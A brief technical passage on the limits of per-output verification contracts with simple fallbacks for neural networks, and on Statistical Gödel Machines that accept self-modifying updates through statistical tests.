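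The main limitation of this approach is that it only covers rules that a program can check on each output, such as a limit on a score. Checking one output can't establish whether a network would predict a different score for an otherwise identical student of another gender, or whether its average accuracy is above 90%. A contract also can't ensure that an answer is good if nobody can write down what makes it good. The fallback has to be simple enough to verify, so it may be a poor answer, such as refusing to act. Training can make the fallback less common, but the proof puts no limit on how often the program uses it.

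Statistical Gödel Machines, proposed in 2025 for systems that modify themselves, instead accept an update when a statistical test shows, at a chosen confidence level, that it improves performance. The test can cover qualities that no contract can express, but it only limits the probability of accepting a harmful update.
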